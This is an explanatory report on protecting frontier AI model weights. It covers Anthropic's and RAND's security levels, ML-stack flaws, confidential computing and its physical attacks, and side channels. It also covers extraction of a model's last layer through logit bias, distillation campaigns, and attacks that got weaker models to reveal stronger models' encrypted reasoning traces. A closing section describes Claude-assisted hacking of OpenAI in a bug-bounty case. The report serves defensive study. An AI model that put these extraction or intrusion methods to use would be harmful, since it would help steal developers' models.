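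Anthropic described a limit on outgoing bandwidth as a control more particular to protecting weights. It called this limit preliminary and did not say how low it was. It expected that "over time" the limit would become low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to take the weights before being noticed, even after badly compromising its systems. To set up the limit, the company had to learn how data was leaving its network, which also helped it detect other attacks. In the longer run, Anthropic thought it might have to move the weights to isolated networks.

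Anthropic hoped that the one distinctive control among more than 100 would work after many of the others had failed. The control is therefore more important than its share of the list, and that small share is weaker support for the conventional view than it seems.

ASL-3 is also less ambitious than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 should stop a researcher who decides to take the model. Anthropic excluded such people from the scope of ASL-3 if they already had access to the systems that handle weights or could request it, although the bandwidth limit and the second approval should still hinder them. It also excluded states that target the company specifically. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the 5% that RAND suggests for a large company at SL3.

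The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to keep or improve the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. It does not promise to reach that level unilaterally, because it argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

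Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had launched "moonshot" research projects into ways of keeping out the best-funded attackers. It also plans to log all critical model development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Neither project looks much like work that a company could hand to an ordinary security team.

Other developers are harder to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for an earlier version of its policy, and the median was 18%. On the criteria for safeguards, including those against theft, the median was 21%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider",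 which leave them free to decide later.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with a low score may still guard its weights well. They don't show how many developers limit how much data leaves their machines, or whether any of those limits is low enough to stop a thief who compresses the weights.

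## The software and hardware that run models

A cap on outgoing data slows down a thief who can already read the weights, but it would be better to stop him from reading them at all. Encrypting the file that holds the weights isn't enough. Ordinary chips can only calculate with unencrypted numbers, so anyone who controls a machine while it runs a model can read the weights in its memory.

The ML stack partly determines how easily an attacker can take control. Few security professionals from other industries have worked on the products in it, so it matters to employers whether securing them is the usual work of finding and fixing flaws or a separate skill.

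### The layers of the stack

A server that runs a large language model has roughly five layers, from the hardware up:

- The *accelerator* is the chip that does the calculations, usually a graphics processor (GPU). It has its own built-in software, or firmware, and the operating system controls it through a driver.
- The *container* is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. It also keeps the program apart from others on the same machine.
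- The *framework* is a library of code for building and training models, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow.
- The *model server* takes in requests, passes them to the model and sends back the answers.
- The *model file* holds the weights. Some file formats can also hold code, which runs when someone loads the model.

Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that this infrastructure was "shockingly insecure", even compared with other software. He blamed the rush to get products to market. GPU firmware usually went unaudited, and the software for training models depended on a huge number of other packages. The documentation for some of the main tools warned that they were not meant for secure environments. RAND noted that people kept reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers, and that no public programme paid outsiders to look for them.

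### What it takes to find a flaw

We can use RAND's own examples to test its claim that attacks on the ML stack may take less skill at finding flaws but more knowledge of machine learning. The last column of the table is a judgement based on what went wrong in each case.

| Case | Layer | What went wrong | Knowledge needed to find or use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | Accelerator | A program could read another program's data in GPU memory, possibly including weights | How GPUs handle memory |
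| ShellTorch | Model server | An attacker could run his own code on TorchServe, which serves PyTorch models | Standard research on server software |
| Hugging Face's Transformers library | Framework | The library did not restrict its inputs enough, so an attacker could run code remotely | Standard research on software |
| PyTorch-nightly | Framework | An attacker replaced a package that the test version of PyTorch relied on | How programmers install packages |
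| LangChain | Applications built on a model | A prompt could make the application run code | How models respond to prompts |

Only the LangChain flaw clearly required knowledge of models, and an Nvidia team that tests AI systems found it. LeftoverLocals required specialist knowledge of graphics processors, which people also use for games and scientific computing. The other three are well-known kinds of problem, though the products are unfamiliar. These cases support the first half of RAND's claim better than the second, although RAND chose them as illustrations and they all date from 2024 or earlier.

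Attackers have exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many AI companies use. The flaws gave them access to models and sensitive data, but one thing they used that access for was mining cryptocurrency on the victims' machines, which requires no knowledge of the models.

Machine learning expertise matters more once an attacker has broken in. An attacker who can run code on a model server may be able to copy the weights as ordinary files. But one who can only read fragments of GPU memory has to work out which fragments are weights, which layer they belong to and how to reassemble them. An experienced vulnerability researcher might need a machine learning engineer's help with that.

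### Attacks through suppliers

In the PyTorch-nightly case, PyTorch's test version relied on a package called torchtriton. The attacker put a malicious version of torchtriton on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download Python code. The malicious package sent out sensitive data from the machines that installed it, without the attacker having to break into an AI developer.

Russian intelligence used a similar approach, on a much larger scale, against customers of the software company SolarWinds. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations downloaded. They picked more than 200 valuable targets, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had undetected access for about 14 months. Neither attack depended on how models work, but an AI developer has some extra suppliers to worry about. An attacker could also tamper with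 GPUs or with a model that the developer downloads, or compromise the people or companies that label training data.

The defence is harder to delegate to someone without AI experience. At SL4, RAND wants machines with access to the weights to run only thoroughly reviewed software. It doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they rely on so many other packages. A developer would have to either put a very large effort into securing them or build its own replacement. A conventional security engineer can list the packages and check where they came from, but deciding which ones a training system can do without requires someone who builds such systems.

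Even routine updates can be awkward. Under RAND's SL3, developers must install critical security fixes on production systems within seven days. A developer that applied this rule to a two-month training run might have to stop thousands of GPUs several times. It would also have to check that a new driver had not slowed the run or changed its results.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. For a model that serves customers, a typical design works like this:

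1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key elsewhere. The server receives only the encrypted file.
2. The server's main processor (CPU) starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the operating system never has. The GPU starts in a confidential mode.
3. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces a similar report. This proof is known as *attestation*.
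4. The developer's key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key into the protected area.
5. The approved software decrypts the weights there and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
6. Customers' questions arrive encrypted, and the model's answers leave encrypted.

RAND asks for something stricter at SL4. The hardware should generate the key inside the protected area and never let it out. Only code that someone has audited and signed in advance should run there, and it should be able to output only the model's response.

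The audit is necessary because attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. If the approved model server has a flaw like ShellTorch, an attacker's code may run inside the protected area, next to the decrypted weights. An insider who can change the list of approved software can add a program that leaks the weights. Confidential computing reduces how much software a developer has to trust, but someone still has to find the flaws in the rest. It also doesn't stop a customer from learning from the model's answers.

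### Whether it is ready to use

In mid-2024 RAND considered confidential computing on GPUs too new for production. By September 2025 Microsoft and Google offered it in their clouds on Nvidia's H100 chip, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). But the H100 did not encrypt its own memory or the fast direct links between GPUs, so when a model was spread over several chips, the traffic between them had to go through the CPU to stay secure. According to the study, Nvidia's next generation fixes both problems, but no cloud company yet offered those chips in confidential mode.

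The newer chips lose little speed when serving models if engineers set them up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without the protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The protection slowed serving by about 1% to 3% in the best configurations, but by 30% to 40% with some standard software. It slowed training by 10% to 13%. For a developer serving customers with 100,000 GPUs, a 35% slowdown instead of 3% would mean losing the capacity of another 32,000 GPUs.

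Much of the slowdown came from how the CPU sends instructions to the GPU. In confidential mode, each instruction travels over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that imitated a language model and sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation. Confidential mode made each step 2.4 times slower when the CPU sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4% slower when it bundled them all into one.

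Making this protection fast enough to use is AI-specific work, even though the protection is general. A cloud security engineer can set up encryption and attestation, but someone who doesn't know how a model generates text may conclude that the protection is too slow and turn it off. The engineer also has fewer tools for finding the cause of a slowdown. In confidential computing mode, Nvidia disables detailed performance tracing and restricts precise timers because both could leak data.

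Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, and they assumed the system was secure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines the security of Nvidia's design. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. That could matter for the largest models. Eight B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a two-terabyte model would need a second machine unless the developer compressed it. The largest model they tested has 397 billion weights, or about 0.4 terabytes at the precision they used.

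In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still described the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial. OpenAI was working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, on confidential systems for serving models. The remaining obstacles included managing keys at scale, responding to a break-in without being able to look inside the protected area, and the lack of a common way to prove what different manufacturers' chips were running. Most of the effort had gone into serving models, although the systems that train them hold equally sensitive material.

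The technology has advanced since RAND's assessment. A developer can now turn it on in leading chips with tolerable overhead, but fitting it into the systems that serve a frontier model still takes substantial engineering work.

### Physical attacks on the protected area

In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks that get secrets out of trusted execution environments. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in both attacks, the attacker opens the server and fits a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

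The attacks exploit a shortcut in how current processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address under the same encryption key always produces the same encrypted result. Suppose a program writes the bits of a secret key to one address, one at a time, with nothing else alongside them. Each 0 produces one encrypted pattern, A, and each 1 produces another, B. An attacker who records the sequence ABBA knows that the bits are either 0110 or 1001, without having broken the encryption.

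Real programs are more complicated, but TEE.fail relies on the same weakness to infer secrets from encrypted memory traffic that it records. Battering RAM uses the interposer to make several addresses point to the same physical memory location, then exploits the overlap.

Both attacks target the server's main memory rather than the GPU's, but they may still expose the weights because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU. In the design above, the CPU receives the key in its protected area and decrypts the weights before passing them to the GPU. An attacker who could extract the key there might not need to attack the GPU.

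A proper fix would require changing how processors encrypt memory. An older version of Intel's technology for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it slowed the computer down. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

How much this matters depends on who controls the building. In a developer's own data centre, conventional physical security can help a lot, because an attacker has to get past guards and cameras and leave a device that an inspection might find. But Gekker and colleagues also see confidential computing as a way for developers to run closed models on hardware they don't own, such as a customer's servers. There, the attacker may own the building and have unlimited time with the machine. RAND anticipated this problem in 2024, when it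 made protection against physical attacks a condition for SL4 and noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet provide it.

### Secrets that leak through power and time

TEE.fail is a side-channel attack that uses memory traffic. Other side-channel attacks measure a machine's power use. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a well-known example from RSA, a common form of encryption. RSA raises one number to the power of another, which computers usually do by squaring and multiplying. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so a thief who measures the power use can tell them apart.

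Suppose the secret power is 13, which is 1101 in binary. The computer starts with x for the first 1. For each later digit it squares the result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by x:

x → x² → x³ → x⁶ → x¹² → x¹³

The thief sees the sequence square, multiply, square, square, multiply. A square followed by a multiplication means 1, and a square alone means 0, so he reads 1, 0, 1. Putting the first 1 in front gives him 1101.

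Side channels usually leak data slowly, and RAND reports that many people think nobody could steal a full set of weights this way. But a thief who has the encrypted file needs only the key, which is commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, about 60 billion times smaller than a two-terabyte model. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room, and studies in which information leaked between GPUs or between applications sharing them.

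Preventing these leaks is mainly a job for experts in hardware and cryptography, and protecting a target of intelligence services takes state-level expertise. Some of the defences still depend on the model. For example, RAND's SL5 requires that a model's running time not depend on the values of its weights. An engineer has to know which parts of the calculation vary in time, and how to even them out without making the whole service much slower.

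### A secure device for the weights

RAND's SL5 and the 2026 agenda both propose a more radical solution, keeping the weights in a device that never releases them. Companies already protect encryption keys this way. A *hardware security module* stores a key and uses it on request, but has no function for exporting it. The organisations that certify the identity of websites protect their most important keys in a similar way.

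RAND proposes a version for machine learning, in which the weights stay inside a tamperproof case. The device would answer questions and allow limited fine-tuning, and its hardware, not just its software, would block any request that could reveal the weights. A developer could train the model on an isolated network, load it into devices there and let only the devices leave. RAND knew of nobody who had built one. It did not resolve how the devices would share the work of running a large model, or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the results of fine-tuning.

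The secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose is similar but is meant mainly for running models to answer questions. They argue that even the best confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Because it would be much simpler than a normal GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it work as intended.

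Their plan includes three projects that call for quite different skills.

- *A safe interface.* The device has to give useful answers without gradually revealing the weights. Designers might return only the likeliest next words, add small random errors or look for suspicious patterns of questions. Gekker and colleagues expect this to need experts in hardware security, machine learning theory and mathematical privacy, who may have to redesign the model as well.
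- *A restricted chip.* The chip would keep the weights in memory that can be written only once, with fixed paths to a separate area for questions and answers. A separate monitor would check that it performed only permitted operations. Its designers would need to know exactly which calculations a language model requires.
- *A tamper-resistant case.* The case has to detect an intruder and erase its contents, and also hide the chip's power use and radio emissions. Existing standards were not written with the most capable states in mind, so this calls for state-grade expertise. RAND recommends getting advice from national security agencies.

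Much of this work is research. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a hardware security module can safely offer, and Gekker and colleagues say that no comparable work exists for AI models. Existing modules also contain fairly simple chips, while one for AI models would need something closer to a full GPU.

The restrictions that make such a device safe would also make it inconvenient. Memory that accepts weights only once may not suit a developer that updates its model every few weeks, and a chip built for today's models may not run later ones. Deciding how much flexibility to give up requires knowing both how an intelligence service would attack the device and how researchers expect models to change.

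## Copying a model through its answers

A device that never releases its weights still has to send answers to customers, and two of the attacks on RAND's list use those answers. Model extraction recovers some of the actual weights, and distillation trains another model to imitate the original.

### Why answers carry information about weights

A language model calculates its answer from the customer's text and its own weights. The customer knows the text and sees the answer, so each exchange is like an equation in which the weights are the unknowns. For most of a large model, these equations are too complicated to solve, but those for the last layer are much simpler.

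By the time the calculation reaches this layer, the model has reduced the text to a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of the list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, which gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = last layer × hidden state

The service then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

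A tiny model with a width of one and a vocabulary of three tokens might have the weights 2, 5 and 1 in its last layer. If the hidden state is 2, the scores are 4, 10 and 2. If it is 3, they are 6, 15 and 3. A customer who sees many sets of scores will notice that they are always in the ratio 2:5:1. He can conclude that the width is one, because a single number fixes all three scores. He also knows the last layer's weights, except for their scale, since weights of 4, 10 and 2 with hidden states half as large would produce the same scores.

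### What the 2024 attack recovered

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did the same to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). If a model has a width of 2,048, the first 2,048 or so lists of scores are independent of one another, but every later list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker finds the width by counting the independent lists. Standard matrix algebra then gives the attacker the last layer, apart from an unknown table that corresponds to the scale in the tiny model.

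No commercial service showed customers all the scores. But OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five and compare their probabilities with that of the token that was already the most likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering all the scores for one prompt took 25,000 requests.

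The attack was still cheap. The table covers four of the five OpenAI models that Carlini and colleagues tested, with OpenAI's permission.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

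OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish them for the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers chose not to extract the last layer of either model.

One layer is a very small part of a model, and nobody can run the model with that layer alone. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers, which do more than multiply their input by a matrix. Earlier researchers had copied whole networks by changing the input very slightly and watching the output, but only small networks of a simple kind. A language model takes whole tokens as input, so an attacker can't make such slight changes.

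After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can remove logit bias, refuse requests that combine it with probabilities, or add noise to the scores. Each of these defenses makes the API less useful to honest customers. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker can use logit bias to raise a token's score step by step until the model picks it, and the size of the increase shows how far behind the token was.

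*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports an independent discovery of the same leak but presents it as much less of a concern. It concludes that the leak's benefits outweigh the harm to providers, partly because customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly changed its model.

Later work has not come much closer to the full weights. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theory of copying a simplified class of models, some of which date back to the 1950s. *What do your logits know?* (2026) shows that scores still reveal more than providers might expect. Using only the 20 highest scores, the researchers could predict details their question hadn't asked about better than chance. But those details concern what the model was processing, not its weights.

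So defending against extraction takes some AI-specific work, but perhaps not much. An ordinary security reviewer would probably have thought logit bias was a harmless setting, and only people who knew the mathematics of the model's last layer saw the danger. After they found it, providers could deal with it by changing a few API options.

### How distillation works

Distillation is a standard way of making small, cheap models, and AI developers routinely use it on their own. The model that produces the training data is the teacher, and the one that learns from it is the student. To copy someone else's model, a company would typically:

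1. start with a student that it has trained itself or downloaded;
2. write prompts about the abilities it wants, such as programming, and send them to the teacher;
3. collect the answers and throw out the bad ones;
4. train the student to give similar answers to the same prompts.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in training. A copier can also ask the teacher to write new practice problems for the student. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that these stages reinforce one another. A student that starts stronger can solve harder problems, so it learns more from the next round of training. A copier gets this head start without having to work up to it.

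The copier gets a model that resembles the teacher on the tasks it was trained for. The copier doesn't get the teacher's weights or the abilities its prompts didn't cover, and it still needs a good model to start from, chips and engineers. It also has to start copying again whenever the teacher improves. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese company, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Someone who stole the weights would get all of the model's abilities at once, but would also have to steal again to get a newer model.

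The student is also unlikely to have the teacher's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, warns that a student could learn from harmless programming answers and then use the same skills to help with cyberattacks that the teacher would refuse.

The most valuable material for a copier may be the reasoning trace, which many current models write out before they answer. It includes false starts and corrections that the final answer leaves out, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide it and show customers a summary at most. OpenAI tested how much the trace helps by training two copies of a student model on programming and defensive security tasks, where one saw the exact reasoning of the model being copied and the other saw only what a customer would see. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026),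 the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After a further round, it was ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, it did worse. Hidden reasoning seems to help a copier, but a student can learn a lot without it.

### The campaigns of 2026

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The last column of the table divides the requests by the accounts.

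| Account by | Accused | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, September | A group with people linked to Moonshot at its core, over two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

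MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google also published evidence of such campaigns at about the same time.

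Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes distillation cases, one of which involved the company's most capable class of models. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had passed its own customers' requests on to Claude (the second case in the table). The OpenAI figures cover requests made on 24 and 25 July. These requests tried to get hidden reasoning but did not necessarily succeed, and OpenAI wasn't sure whether one group was behind them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

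On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The extraction had involved millions of interactions since at least late 2024, the agencies said, according to MeriTalk. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

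The figures don't support a claim that strong. Even a small open model such as Qwen2-1.5B learned from trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens of copied answers can't replace most of a model's training. They could still matter a great deal in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and use tools, the abilities Anthropic said the copiers wanted.

China rejects the accusations. The Chinese embassy called similar claims in an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that, after the September advisory, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation.

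The developers making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the developers' logs. Anthropic also used its February report to argue for limits on chip exports to China, but it said that in some cases other companies had seen the same groups on their own services. The US agencies accused the same three companies and three more, though some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the developers.

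The surge of requests to OpenAI can't have helped to train the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot released on 16 July, because the surge came more than a week later. However, the activity had begun on a small scale on 1 July.

The best independent evidence comes from researchers who recovered some of the hidden reasoning of American models. They gave other models the first few words of it and compared their continuations with the original. Kimi K3's were often strikingly similar, while those from a DeepSeek model and from Inkling, made by the American company Thinking Machines, were not. The researchers said this "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*.

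### Hidden reasoning that moved between models

Providers hide their models' reasoning from customers but don't want to store every trace, so they encrypt each one and send it to the customer's computer, which returns it with the next request. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a weaker model from the same company could read a stronger model's trace and reveal it, without anyone breaking the encryption. The researchers told the companies, which changed their systems, and the same attacks stopped working.

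OpenAI's fix was incomplete. In August, the security firm Xint discovered that reasoning could still move between models through a feature that condenses long conversations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, and Xint made the flaw public three days later. Xint argued that the flaw made it possible to distil OpenAI's best models at scale, but it didn't report training a model on what it recovered.

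Much of this resembles mistakes that web developers have dealt with for decades. The providers' systems accepted an encrypted item without checking closely enough where it came from or which model was about to read it. Part of OpenAI's later solution is also conventional. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, in the GPT-6.2 models released in November, the API ties each trace to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read it.

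Any model that can read a reasoning trace might repeat it to a customer, and this part of the problem is specific to AI. A reviewer has to know every feature that passes reasoning to a model, and how easily someone could get that model to reveal it. OpenAI also trained its new models to refuse such requests, and uses other programs to check their inputs and outputs.

In OpenAI's own tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with the original GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. The 16,000 requests of 24 and 25 July would have produced about 8,600 traces at the 54% rate and 32 at the 0.2% rate. Determined human attackers may do better than the automated ones, but a copier needs thousands of examples, while someone stealing the weights file needs to succeed only once. A defence that usually works is therefore more useful against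 distillation than against theft.

### Whether distillation is theft

RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks because it can give the copier a functional equivalent of the model. If the copy can do what the original does, the original's developer loses much of its lead, just as it would if someone had stolen the weights. Someone who wants to use the model to build a weapon could also do so about as well with a good imitation as with the original weights.

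The terminology adds to the confusion. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) gives "model extraction attacks" as another name for distillation, although distillation doesn't extract any weights. Anthropic called the Chinese companies' actions illicit, but the specific offences it named were breaking its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

Others see distillation as normal competition. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended it as an important principle of how open-source AI works and warned that restricting it would disadvantage the United States. Tom's Hardware notes that American developers can be accused of training on pirated books and other people's web pages. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling.

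These arguments are partly about different acts. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is dishonest whatever the copier does with the answers. Training on answers that a company has paid for is harder to condemn, especially when the seller trained its own model on other people's work. Neither act gives anyone the weights. If distillation counted as weight theft, developers would be losing their best models' weights all the time, yet nobody has confirmed a single such loss.

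It therefore makes more sense to treat distillation as a separate way of losing some of the weights' value. Preventing it takes the same work whatever the developer calls it.

### Sorting the defences

The table sorts the main defences by what the people doing the work need to know.

| Defence | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Checking who customers are before giving them access | Conventional |
| Linking accounts that share payment methods, addresses or timing | Conventional |
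| Banning fake accounts and working with cloud companies to close others | Conventional |
| Sharing signs of an attack with other developers | Conventional |
| Limiting how many requests a customer can make | Conventional to enforce, AI-specific to set |
| Tying hidden reasoning to one customer and conversation | Conventional, with AI-specific review |
| Recognising prompts that someone is using to copy the model | AI-specific |
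| Withholding scores, or showing summaries instead of full reasoning | AI-specific |
| Training the model not to reveal its reasoning | AI-specific |
| Making answers less useful as training data | AI-specific |

The first four are anti-fraud work, which banks and online shops do every day. Their staff would recognise the evidence in Anthropic's February report. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and Anthropic used details attached to the requests to trace the accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

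A per-account limit on requests would not have stopped these campaigns. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach, and those in OpenAI's July case averaged about four suspicious requests each. A useful limit has to cover a whole group of accounts, so the developer first has to work out which ones belong together. Limits are more effective against the 2024 version of extraction, which needed millions of very unusual requests.

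Recognising what a group of accounts is doing takes knowledge of how people train models. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one ability that would be valuable in training.

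The two kinds of work are much more effective together, so a developer would want both kinds of staff working on the same cases. In an invented example, a service has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fake, and a program that reads prompts flags 90% of the fake accounts and 1% of the honest ones. That is 21,600 fake accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so banning every flagged account would mostly punish innocent customers. If the anti-fraud team has an equally accurate check on payments, and the two checks make their mistakes independently, both will flag about 19,400 of the fake accounts but only about 1,000 of the honest ones.

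Changing the answers themselves is harder. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's output less useful for copying without making it worse for customers. These aims conflict because the clear, complete and correct answers customers want are also good training data for a student model. Testing whether a change works requires training student models on the altered answers, which is machine learning research.

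Some copying may be impossible for either kind of specialist to stop. Tom's Hardware reports that model developers have also bought logs of legitimate users' conversations with chatbots on other companies' services. The company whose model is copied then has no fake account to ban and no strange pattern of prompts to notice, because real people asked the questions for their own reasons.

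## AI systems as attackers and insiders

RAND scored the attacks in 2024 and defined attackers by the people, time and money they had. AI models can now do some of those people's work. Developers have also given AI agents access to their own systems, where an agent that misbehaves is already past the outer defences. Both changes could make RAND's scores out of date.

### How fast hacking ability has grown

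The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long a human expert would need for them. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 80% reliability succeeds at about 80% of tasks that would take the expert an hour. AISI's February 2026 estimate used 80% reliability and limited models to 2.5 million tokens, according to AISI, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

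In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though it was unclear whether a new trend had begun. Mythos was also the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

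Over two years, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold. AISI's trend starts after RAND published its study, so RAND's scores reflect none of this growth.

The results don't translate directly into new scores. AISI calls its set of tasks narrow, and a model that does well on them may do worse in a company's network with defenders watching. But a real attacker can use more than 2.5 million tokens.

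### How three researchers reached OpenAI's code

A better test is what people have done with these models against a real AI developer. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, who work for Hacktron and use those online names, got into OpenAI's internal code in July 2026.

On 23 July, hackers started looking at how OpenAI's public discussion forum handled uploaded pictures. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to examine the image software, and it found that some security fixes were missing. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, the model's first attempts to write a working attack failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had written an attack that worked.

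The attack gave the researchers control of the forum's server early on 25 July. People could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and because of a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system, the login tokens on the server also worked on ChatGPT. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees, and the researchers could use an employee's account to reach the company's code. They proposed a harmless change to one file as proof, then stopped.

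OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500. It said the award was for the flaw on its side, because its rules excluded testing on the forum. OpenAI also told Mint that it had revoked the affected tokens and narrowed what such tokens could do. It said its review had found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories.

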